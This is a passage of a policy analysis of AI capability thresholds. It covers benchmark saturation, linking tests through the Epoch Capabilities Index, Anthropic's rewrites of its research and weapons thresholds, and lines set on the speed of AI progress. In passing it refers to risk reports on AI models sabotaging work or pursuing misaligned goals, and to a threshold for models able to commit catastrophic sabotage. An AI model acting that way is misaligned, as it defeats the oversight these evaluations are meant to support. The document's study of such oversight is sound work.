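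People who test hacking ability describe the same shortage. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says the company's AI agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. By the end of 2025, the company considered those benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin sells simulated AI attacks, so it benefits from the view that standard tests are inadequate, but the 93% scores on Cybench also suggest they are. Slater wants tests of longer attacks in realistic networks that also measure how much effort or money an attack takes. Such measures have no maximum score, so they can still show improvement after every leading model has succeeded.

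Contamination mostly makes a pass less convincing. If a model fails a test despite having seen some of the answers, that is stronger evidence than usual that it lacks the ability. An old public test that is both leaked and saturated is therefore weak evidence either way, since a high score may come from memory and hardly any model gets a low one.

### HLE and HLE-Diamond

When a test wears out, its makers often repair it and keep the name. HLE's makers removed errors that readers had reported in early 2025, and the Center for AI Safety continued to correct a separate version, HLE-Rolling. In September 2026, the center replaced some of HLE-Rolling's easy questions with harder ones from a held-out set. HLE-Diamond is a refined version with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge.

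Correcting answers tends to raise a model's score and replacing easy questions lowers it, so nobody can predict even the direction of the change without testing. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 150 of which have wrong official answers, and a model gets 60% of the other 850 right but no credit on the 150. It scores 51%. Correcting the 150 answers raises its score to about 60%. If the makers then replace 200 questions it solved with harder ones, and it solves 50 of those, its score falls to 45%. With the line at 50%, the same model would be above it on the original and corrected tests but below it after the replacements.

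Artificial Analysis warns that its scores on HLE and HLE-Diamond are not directly comparable, partly because of images. Its HLE score covers only the 2,158 text-only questions, while 272 of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond include images. A model that can't take images gets only the text of those 272 questions, but Artificial Analysis still grades it on all 1,000. If such a model solves 80% of the text-only questions in both versions and none of those with images, it scores 80% on HLE and 58% on HLE-Diamond. It would then pass a 70% threshold on HLE but fail the same threshold on HLE-Diamond.

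The AI judge can also differ. Scale Labs used OpenAI's o3-mini to mark answers on HLE, while Artificial Analysis uses GPT-5.6 Luna for HLE-Diamond. Scale Labs expects only small differences between judges, but even a small one can change the verdict when a score is near the threshold. A developer that promised safeguards at "50% on HLE" therefore has to find the HLE-Diamond score that represents the same ability before switching tests, rather than keep the 50%.

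### Linking the tests through shared models

Linking starts by giving both tests to the same models. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 18% |
| B | 73% | 27% |
| C | 82% | 38% |
| D | 88% | 50% |

Suppose the line on the old test was 85%, halfway between the scores of models C and D. The midpoint of their scores on the new test is 44%, so 44% is the converted line. A later model that takes only the new test and scores 60% would be well above it. The converted line stands for the same ability as the old one, and is much lower because the new test is harder.

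This works for two tests that share several models, and the research group Epoch AI extends it to dozens of tests with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If some models took the first and second tests, and others took the second and third, the second test links the other two even if no model took both the first and the third. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

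The method gives each model one number for its capability and each test two numbers, one for its difficulty and one for its slope. They combine as follows:

expected score = logistic(slope × (model capability − test difficulty))

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the recorded scores at once.

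The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding ten to every model's capability and every test's difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to its *Methodology*. A model must have at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% reveal little about its capability.

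To convert a line, testers run the formula backwards on the old test and forwards on the new one. If the old test has a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1, the capability that corresponds to 85% is:

130 + ln(0.85 / 0.15) / 0.1 = 147.3

On a new test with a difficulty of 150 and the same slope, a model with a capability of 147.3 should score logistic(0.1 × (147.3 − 150)), or about 43%. This nearly matches the 44% from the table because the four invented models follow the same formula, with capabilities of 135, 140, 145 and 150.

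A capability of 147.3 is roughly the level of OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025. Epoch AI estimates o3's capability at 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. If a developer defined its line as "o3's level", the uncertainty in that estimate alone could put the converted line anywhere from 39% to 46% on the new test.

The same formula shows how much information a saturated test loses. Suppose the old test has 200 questions, and we use the Wilson interval to allow for chance. A model that gets half of them right has a capability between about 127 and 133, while a model that gets 98% right could be between about 159 and 178. A perfect score puts the model above about 169 and sets no upper limit.

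The slope determines how soon this happens. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. Raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. A line on ARC-AGI therefore identifies a level of ability more precisely, but models pass through the test's useful range much faster. *A benchmark is a sensor* relates this to how the questions vary in difficulty. A test whose questions are all about equally hard is sensitive to a narrow range of ability, while a broad mixture covers a wider range with fewer questions at each level. A tester choosing a replacement should look for a test that places the converted line near the middle of its range and has enough questions at that level.

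### When the link breaks

Every conversion of this kind assumes that models differ along a single scale of ability, so a model that does better on the old test should also do better on the new one. Ho and colleagues found that this holds reasonably well on average, with important exceptions. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

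A line converted from a programming test to a visual one would therefore depend on whose models were used to link the two tests. In the worked example, suppose Claude models performed on the new test as if they were five points less capable than on the old one, and Gemini models as if they were five points more capable. Linking through Claude models would put the line at 32%, while linking through Gemini models would put it at 56%. The average of the two would not correspond to any single ability.

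The danger is greatest when the new test measures something entirely different, because the formula still produces a converted line. Testers can check for this by leaving a few models that took both tests out of the calculation, predicting their new scores from their old ones, and comparing the predictions with the real scores. If the errors are as large as the differences the line is meant to detect, the tests shouldn't be linked.

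A new test can shift the line even if it measures the right ability. Most models do badly on new tests, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests as a result. If the new test's real difficulty is 145 instead of 150, the correct line in the worked example is 56%, not 43%. A tester who used 43% would declare that models about five points below the original line had crossed it. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's version of the index, describes a related shortage of hard benchmarks. Most of the index's benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made its position on the scale less certain.

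Faulty questions can also distort the conversion, because the formula assumes that a capable enough model can score 100%. If 5% of the old test's official answers are wrong, a model that scores 85% has answered 89.5% of the sound questions correctly. If the difficulty and slope describe only the sound questions, that score corresponds to a capability of 151.4 instead of 147.3, and the line on the new test should be 53%. It is better to repair the old test and regrade the saved answers before linking.

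Linking two tests also requires models that have been run on both, and these are often scarce. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons and found that 20 of their 38 benchmarks had fewer than five models in common with METR's data. Developers worsen the shortage when they withdraw old models, because nobody outside the company can then run them on a new test. Testers should therefore run the new test on several older models while they still can, including some that scored above the line and some that scored below it.

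Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy. But they may be misleading as links between the old and new tests. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of these models tend to optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If a linking model had been trained for the old test but not the new one, its old score would overstate its ability, and the converted line would be too low. Using models from several developers, both open and closed, makes it easier to spot one that doesn't fit.

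Lewis's objection that the ECI's units may not be equal in size is less of a problem here than for measuring progress. To convert a line, testers need to find the score on the new test that represents the same ability as the line on the old one. They don't need to know how far apart two abilities are. The shape of the curve still matters if no shared model scored near the line, because the conversion then relies on the formula to estimate the matching score.

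A developer might drop individual tests and set its line directly on the index, say at 147.3. That line would outlast any one benchmark, but it could move without anyone deciding to move it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the group recalculates all the scores together whenever it adds data, so a model's score can change without a new test. The group may also revisit the two models that fix the scale. Highly specialised models can also score low on the index despite being very capable in their own field, so a model built for hacking could stay below a general line meant to catch it.

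Testers who use the index should save the version they used, with its data and code, and keep the old scores fixed when they calculate later models' scores. Testers who convert a line to a new test have to choose the shared models and the method before anyone runs the next model on that test. They should also record the uncertainty in the converted line. If the line could be anywhere from 39% to 46%, a model has crossed it only if the whole uncertainty interval for the model's score is above 46%.

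## When the developer rewrites the threshold

Testers who convert a line to a new test try to keep the ability behind it the same. But a developer can change that ability by rewriting the threshold's definition, and then even a frozen test no longer measures what the threshold describes. The best-documented case is Anthropic, which has issued nine versions of its RSP since September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a changelog with reasons for most of the changes. That version, issued in July, was still current in December, according to Anthropic's policy page.

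A new wording can make a threshold easier to cross, harder to cross or only clearer. The table compares the main changes.

| Version | Earlier wording | New wording | Effect on a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Self-replication ability triggers stricter safeguards | The ability is a "checkpoint" that triggers more testing | Less follows from it |
| 2.0, October 2024 | "Prespecified evaluations" | An "affirmative case" that models are "sufficiently far" from thresholds | Unclear, because no score is fixed |
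| 2.1, March 2025 | One threshold for advancing AI research | Two: automating entry-level research, and "dramatic acceleration" | Clearer |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The two research thresholds | "Compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Harder, because the lower threshold is gone |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The single research threshold of version 3.0 | Replace all research staff, or "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress | Clearer, and easier in one respect |
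| 3.3, May 2026 | "Significantly help" make weapons "far beyond" COVID-19 in damage | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts, with damage "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 | Harder on help, easier on damage |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Continuing the trend "could lead" to more acceleration | It "seems likely to lead" to more, and progress must also double the fastest past rate | Harder |

### Fixed tests give way to a written case

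Under the 2023 policy, a model that passed half of the self-replication tasks would have triggered the stricter safeguards that Anthropic calls ASL-3. In October 2024 Anthropic changed this trigger to a checkpoint. When a model reaches the checkpoint, Anthropic tests the model further and speeds up work on safeguards, but no longer has to apply them automatically. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold to have one in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought this level of ability called for ASL-3.

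In the same update, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and promised instead to make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. It argued that predefined tests could miss new risks, or be "overly conservative" and flag models that fell short of the ability people feared. Its best tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

These are real problems, and a written case usefully puts the burden of proof on the developer. But it also lets the developer choose its evidence after seeing the results. Under this rule, the hypothetical developer could argue, without changing its policy, that its third model is still far enough from the dangerous ability.

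Anthropic also published a review of its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced its placeholder self-replication tasks without updating the policy. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the promised sixfold margin below the dangerous level. The new policy extended the time allowed between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic had reasons for both changes, because rushing makes tests worse and nobody could predict the right margin with confidence. Still, in both cases it relaxed a requirement after missing it, and outsiders can see this only because Anthropic disclosed the misses.

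When Anthropic split its research threshold in March 2025, it also dropped its promise to define the tests for the next level of danger by the time it had a model at the current level. This mattered more for freezing than the split did, because the promise was meant to ensure that each threshold existed before any model came near it. Anthropic now considered this approach needlessly complex, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

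By version 3.0, Anthropic said it could not give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold. One part of the research threshold now has a number, 85% on CoBench, but it comes from a risk report, not from the policy.

A developer can also leave a threshold alone and change the safeguards attached to it. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the relevant biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. That reasoning may be right, but a reader who checked only whether the threshold had moved would have missed the change.

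### The research threshold

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two research thresholds, AI R&D-4. That threshold described a model able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked.

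Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the lower threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had a single research threshold, for a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that Anthropic had already used this definition for the upper threshold, AI R&D-5.

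Opus 4.6 falls below the threshold under both wordings, but by very different margins. Anthropic could only just rule out that the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Ruling out that it could double the pace of the whole field's recent progress is much easier. Even so, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported its judgement that the risk from automated research was very low.

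If a model had crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have had to write a case identifying the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. Version 3.0 dropped this requirement. But Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for a model to cross the threshold, and in the new policy it promised regular risk reports covering all its public models. It also added a threshold for models with enough access and autonomy to plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, records that this category applied to that model in April. The rewrite therefore removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching and added one that they soon met, although meeting the new one mainly requires Anthropic to describe the risk.

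Readers soon noticed that the February wording was ambiguous. It could be read to cover both a model that doubled progress in AI capabilities and one that doubled researchers' productivity, although doubling productivity need not double progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified progress in capabilities. It also added a separate way to meet the threshold, which applies if models could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost.

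On its updates page, Anthropic described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, but the changelog mentions "some substantive changes". One replaced a fixed baseline with an estimated one. In February, Anthropic compared progress with the years 2018 to 2024. From April, it compared progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, so the threshold rises if human researchers get faster for other reasons. Another change made the threshold easier to cross, because Anthropic could now act on acceleration that it expected but had not yet observed.

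Version 3.1 took effect on 2 April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, its report on the model's abilities and risks, is dated 7 April. According to *RSP Evaluations*, Anthropic judged, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview did not meet the research threshold. It found that the model could not yet replace the company's research scientists and engineers, particularly the senior ones. This answers the April question about the whole staff, but not Anthropic's early February question about one entry-level researcher.

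According to Mowshowitz, many engineers were starting to say by August that AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. That is very close to the threshold Anthropic had retired. Readers would therefore learn something from a verdict on the old wording that they could not learn from another finding that AI cannot replace everyone.

Anthropic rewrote the threshold again in July. People had asked whether steady or slowing progress would cross the threshold if it was still dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic decided that it would not, because the threshold was meant to mark the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the new wording, progress must be double the rate expected without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate sustained without such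 help over at least three generations of models. If the pace of progress would have halved without AI but AI kept it steady, a developer could have met the April test for doubling but would fail the July one.

Every condition in the July version is at least as demanding as its counterpart in the April version, so anything that crosses the July threshold also crosses the April one. This became useful in November, when Anthropic announced a crossing. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a company filing dated 10 November based the finding on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. One day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

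The February threshold applied once Anthropic determined that "a model could" compress two years of progress into one, and it did not mention expected trends. Anthropic would not yet have crossed it unless an unreleased model already had that ability, so the words "observe or expect", added in April, probably brought the crossing forward. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic rewrote the threshold only to avoid crossing it, though Anthropic had also removed the lower threshold that its models would have reached first.

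An edit to the research threshold can also change when two commitments elsewhere in the policy apply, because Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses that threshold. Anthropic uses the term to decide when a heavily redacted risk report needs outside review. The term also appears in its promise to delay development when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

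### The weapons threshold

Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, those made with new agents. Before May 2026, a model would cross it by significantly helping a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, to make and use a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. The new wording requires that a well-funded team be able to use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom it would otherwise need to design, test, formulate and spread an agent. Anthropic judges what the team would otherwise need by assuming that only the best AI models of 2023 are available, so later models don't raise the baseline.

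Anthropic explained the change briefly, writing that the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern". The new threshold clearly requires a model to provide more help, but a footnote lowers the required damage to the level of COVID-19.

Neither wording is stricter in every case. Suppose a team that already has a leading specialist is designing something much worse than COVID-19. A model that greatly speeds up the team would cross the old threshold but not the new one, because it hasn't replaced the specialist. A model that replaces the specialist for a team whose weapon would be about as damaging as COVID-19 would cross only the new threshold. If a developer reports only that its model is below the new threshold, readers can't tell whether it crossed the old one.

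In its August risk report, Anthropic stated that its models may give significant help to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The old threshold was significant help with a weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The statement doesn't settle whether the models could help with a weapon on that scale, so it doesn't show that they had crossed the old threshold. But if Anthropic had needed to rule the danger out, as it did for Claude Opus 4, "may" would have been a reason to treat the old threshold as crossed.

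The change seems to have made little practical difference for at least one model. gentic.news reports that Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to meet the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and applied protective measures for both. The formal judgment still matters because Anthropic must discuss in its risk reports which thresholds its models have crossed and whether it meets the safety standard it recommends for each. For novel weapons, that standard includes security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the model.

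Mowshowitz thinks replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but he worries about ignoring the other ways a model could help. The simplest fix would have been to add the new threshold and keep the old one.

### The case for letting developers revise

Some thresholds turn out to be mistaken. If Anthropic was right that early self-replication posed little danger, keeping the 2023 trigger would have cost money and delayed models without making anyone safer. A developer that could never correct such a mistake would also have a reason to write vague or very high thresholds from the start. Mowshowitz similarly argues that it is too risky to make a rule strict if it can never be relaxed.

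Another argument is that lighter consequences make it easier to admit a crossing. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. The November announcement is consistent with this, since Anthropic declared a crossing based on expectations when it could have waited for firmer data. But the same change made the admission less useful to people who were relying on the consequences.

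The largest change in version 3.0 was to those consequences. Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if necessary. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It reasons that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

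Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively but came to a more favourable view. They consider it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it wouldn't follow, and they had already doubted that it would pause. They also value the new risk reports and note that existing safeguards stayed in place.

### The case against

Their analysis also describes what was lost. Under the old commitment, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and might have brought in regulators. A risk report that admits an unacceptable risk and defends the release anyway won't have the same effect. Many companies modelled their own policies on Anthropic's, and some may now weaken theirs without adding anything in return. Some people who had believed the commitment was firm also lost trust in Anthropic's other promises.

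Anthropic's commitment had never been unconditional. Williams and Freund show how its escape clause changed between versions. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards in a far more ordinary situation, when another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic's changelog for the October 2024 version doesn't include the wider escape clause among the changes the company considered most notable.

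Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the policy. Anthropic gave no reason there, and Williams and Freund could only suggest that the company no longer considered these risks likely to be catastrophic. A developer should explain deleting a threshold at least as fully as rewording one, because no model can cross a deleted threshold.

Timing can add to the suspicion that a revision is only an excuse. Anthropic made four threshold changes in 2026, each close in time to a decision that depended on the threshold.

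| Change in 2026 | Took effect | Nearby event | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level research threshold removed | 24 February | Opus 4.6 judged below it, 10 February | 14 days |
| Research threshold reworded | 2 April | Mythos Preview system card, 7 April | 5 days |
| Novel-weapons threshold reworded | 26 May | Mythos 5 released, 9 June | 14 days |
| Research threshold reworded again | 8 July | Cut-off date for the August risk report, 15 July | 7 days |

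The timing is weaker evidence than it seems that the thresholds were changed for convenience. If a developer faces a decision of this kind every six weeks, a change on a random date has a two-in-three chance of falling within two weeks of one. Four changes on random dates would all fall that close about 20% of the time. A developer is also most likely to discover that a threshold is badly worded when trying to apply it. But changes made for convenience would fall on the same dates as changes made to fix bad wording, so the timing doesn't show that Anthropic acted in good faith either.

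The timing of the July change could affect whether Anthropic counts as having crossed the research threshold. METR later considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by 15 July, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. A crossing would have been more likely under the April wording, which was less demanding and had been in force until a week earlier.

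Mowshowitz now takes these policies seriously but not literally. He expects a developer to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if the model technically hasn't. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. But a policy applied this way depends on the developer's judgement at the time, and if-then commitments were supposed to reduce that dependence.

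Mowshowitz would let developers revise their thresholds, but he thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher than it is now, above all when a decision is pending. He also thinks developers should sometimes honour a threshold that they have come to think is mistaken. This seems right, because a developer that keeps its commitments only while it agrees with them gives outsiders no more assurance than if it had promised to use good judgement.

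### How to revise a line honestly

Anthropic already does part of what an honest revision needs. It dates each version, keeps the old ones online and records changes in a changelog. It also publishes redlines (copies with every edit marked) for versions 3.1 to 3.4, but not for version 3.0, which was a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers both rewritten thresholds in its introduction.

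The rules for making a change are looser. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose it, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no notice. A delay of, say, three months would give them time to object and make it harder to adjust a threshold for a model about to be released.

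A developer that changes a threshold should name the case that prompted the change and say whether it expects the new threshold to be easier or harder to cross. Anthropic's July explanation comes close, because it describes the disputed case and how the company would now decide it. Its May explanation doesn't, because it says only that the change tracks a threat better, which could be said of almost any edit.

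A developer that rewrites a threshold should report results under both wordings for at least one generation of models, as Epstein did for the old and new AusClinBench lines. If the old wording was ambiguous, the developer can give a verdict for each reading. Similarly, when Anthropic planned to amend its February risk report, METR published reviews of both the original and the expected revision, listed the differences between them, and recommended that readers use the review of the original.

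The old threshold should also continue to apply to any model already in testing, meaning any model for which the developer has a relevant score. If the new threshold is stricter, the developer can immediately apply it alongside the old one. When neither wording is clearly stricter, as with novel weapons, a model should get the safeguards if it crosses either threshold.

The invented developer could have used this procedure to raise its threshold from 75% to 85%. Its third model, at 78%, would still get the safeguards, leaving aside the margin of error, because the developer already had that score when it proposed the change. The new threshold would apply from the fourth model onwards. If that model scored 83%, the developer would report that it had crossed the old threshold but not the new one, and would not have to add the safeguards. The report would show anyone who thought 85% was too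 high which model the revision had exempted.

Keeping the old threshold for one more model generation may mean paying for safeguards that nobody needs. If the cost is unreasonable, the developer can admit that the model has crossed the threshold and publish its reasons for not adding the safeguards. That would break the commitment openly and keep the record of the crossing accurate.

Anthropic's safety roadmap, a list of public goals, is a useful precedent. Anthropic promises to avoid making those goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves each former goal as originally worded, with its target date and outcome. For example, a goal set in February 2026 to find weaknesses in the company's safeguards was due by January 2027 and completed in October. A similar page for retired thresholds could list the last verdict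 under each old wording and the first later model to cross it. The first entry could be the entry-level research threshold, with Opus 4.6 as the last model Anthropic judged to be below it.

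## Lines drawn on the speed of progress

Anthropic will treat the research threshold it kept as met if AI can replace the company's whole research staff, or if AI progress becomes dramatically faster because AI is doing the research. A speed threshold is practical because nobody has to decide which tasks make up a researcher's job, and testers can use scores they already have. But a change in speed shows up only over several models, and it can have many causes besides automated research.

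Anterola and colleagues also based their proposed shared line for automated AI research on the speed of progress. Their test is to measure AI progress numerically, determine a baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. The measure can be a capabilities index such as the ECI. Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI each compute their own version of the index, so testers can compare a rate only with an earlier rate on the same version.

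### Freezing the baseline

A line at "double the usual rate" requires freezing both the multiple and the usual rate. Suppose models gain 15 points a year on some index, and then the yearly gain grows by a third each year, to 20, 26.7 and 35.6 points. The last gain is 2.4 times the original 15, so it crosses the line. But if testers compare each year with the one before, the ratio is 1.33 every time, and if they compare it with the average of the previous three years, the ratio never exceeds 1.73. With either moving baseline, progress could keep accelerating like this indefinitely without crossing the line, because each fast year raises the baseline for the next.

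A baseline can also be too low if testers take it from a slow period, which makes a return to normal look like acceleration. To guard against this, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires progress to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help.

The fastest earlier rate is the firmer of these baselines because it is on record. It is probably too high, since the fastest of several noisy stretches is partly due to luck. A bigger weakness is that the clause gives no date from which AI's help counts as significant. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores rose by about 15 points a year until late 2025. Since then they have risen by about 29 a year, according to the forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*. If significant help began in late 2025, the line is at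 about 30 points a year. If Anthropic later decided that it began in mid-2026, the fast months in between could enter the baseline and move the line to about 58. Anthropic could prevent this by recording the baseline in points a year on a saved version of the index.

### What counts as double

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years of baseline progress in one year. In its illustration, a developer triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its methods each year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Gains from successive years multiply, so doubling the rate means a scaleup of about 81× (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling the yearly scaleup to 18× would give only about 1.3 times the baseline rate.

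AI that automates research mainly improves the methods. If compute still triples, methods must improve 27-fold for the total to reach 81, which is three years of progress at the old rate (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. Cotra (2026) makes a similar calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and estimates that methods would have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast.

Researchers would have to speed up by more than that, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally. If compute is fixed, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. The requirement rises to perhaps 10 times as researchers use up the easier ideas. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times,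 though people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

This is why Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a claim that Claude Mythos Preview had made staff four times as productive. Read literally, the claim means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical employees could do four hours' work in every hour, meetings included. The article describes this as very unlikely. Even if it were true, methods would improve twice as fast as before under Cotra's model. If compute kept growing at its old rate, and methods and compute contributed equally, as in Anthropic's illustration, overall progress would be only 1.5 times as fast.

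### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 61 days after Claude Opus 4.6. Anterola and colleagues put Opus 4.6 at 152 on the index and Mythos Preview at 161, which gives:

(161 − 152) / 61 × 365 ≈ 54 points a year

The baseline is about 16.4 points a year, so this rate is 3.29 times the baseline. The previous model, Opus 4.5, scored 145 and came out 134 days before Mythos Preview. Measured from Opus 4.5, the rate is about 44 points a year, or 2.66 times the baseline. The proposed line is 5 times the baseline, so Mythos Preview is below it from either starting point.

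Anthropic made its own estimates by fitting trend lines that change slope at a chosen model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, reports two of these estimates. The table lists them beside the figures from Anterola and colleagues.

| Starting model | Method | Points a year | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Trend line (Anthropic) | 28.8 | 1.86 |
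| Opus 4.5 | Two scores (Anterola and colleagues) | 44 | 2.66 |
| Opus 4.6 | Two scores (Anterola and colleagues) | 54 | 3.29 |
| Opus 4.6 | Trend line (Anthropic) | 67.4 | 4.28 |

All of these figures describe the same model. It has not crossed a line at 5 by any method, but it has crossed a line at 2 by every method except Anthropic's trend line from Opus 4.5. A developer that freezes a multiple and a baseline but not the starting model can therefore still choose its verdict afterwards.

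Starting from the most recent model gives higher multiples here because scores rose faster in the last step, at 54 points a year, than between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, at about 35. It also makes the result more sensitive to small errors in the scores. The analysis of the jump uses a score of about 153 for Opus 4.6, read off Anthropic's graph, instead of 152. That one-point difference lowers the multiple from 3.29 to 2.92. Over the 134 days since Opus 4.5, a one-point error changes the multiple by only about 0.17, and over a full year by 0.06. Mythos Preview's score was also less certain than usual.

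Release dates have a similar effect. If Anthropic had announced the same model 30 days earlier, the gap from Opus 4.6 would have been 31 days and the multiple about 6.5, well above the proposed line. If it had waited another 30 days, the multiple would have been 2.2. Measured from Opus 4.5, the same changes would give a range of only about 3.4 to 2.2. A developer controls its release dates, so under a rule based on short gaps, it could avoid a crossing by delaying a model for a few weeks.

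A sudden jump may also come from a one-time change, such as a move to a larger class of model. Testers can allow for this by requiring the faster rate to last for a minimum period, such as a year and three models. Anthropic's definition measures progress over a year, and two years of progress at the baseline rate come to about 33 points here. A gain of 9 points in two months can't by itself show that the definition is met, but it could support an expectation that it will be, which the policy also accepts.

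Both two-score estimates are above 2, however, so a rule based on speed alone would have counted Mythos Preview as a crossing at Anthropic's line. Anthropic judged that the model did not meet its threshold. On these figures, that judgment depends on the policy's other condition, that automated research plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling.

A line as low as 2 needs a condition of this kind. In a November 2026 comment on a long-running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the forum user nostalgebraist points out that the leading models' rate of improvement on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024. The cause was probably the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused the doubling, but under a rule based only on speed, it would have counted as evidence of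 automated research.

A multiple of 5 is much harder to reach through a larger model or a better training method, so testers who use that line have less need to argue about causes. But it gives a late warning. In Anthropic's illustration, five years' progress in one year would mean an effective scale-up of 9⁵, or about 59,000×.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has seen more of the evidence than any other outsider to publish on it. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic.

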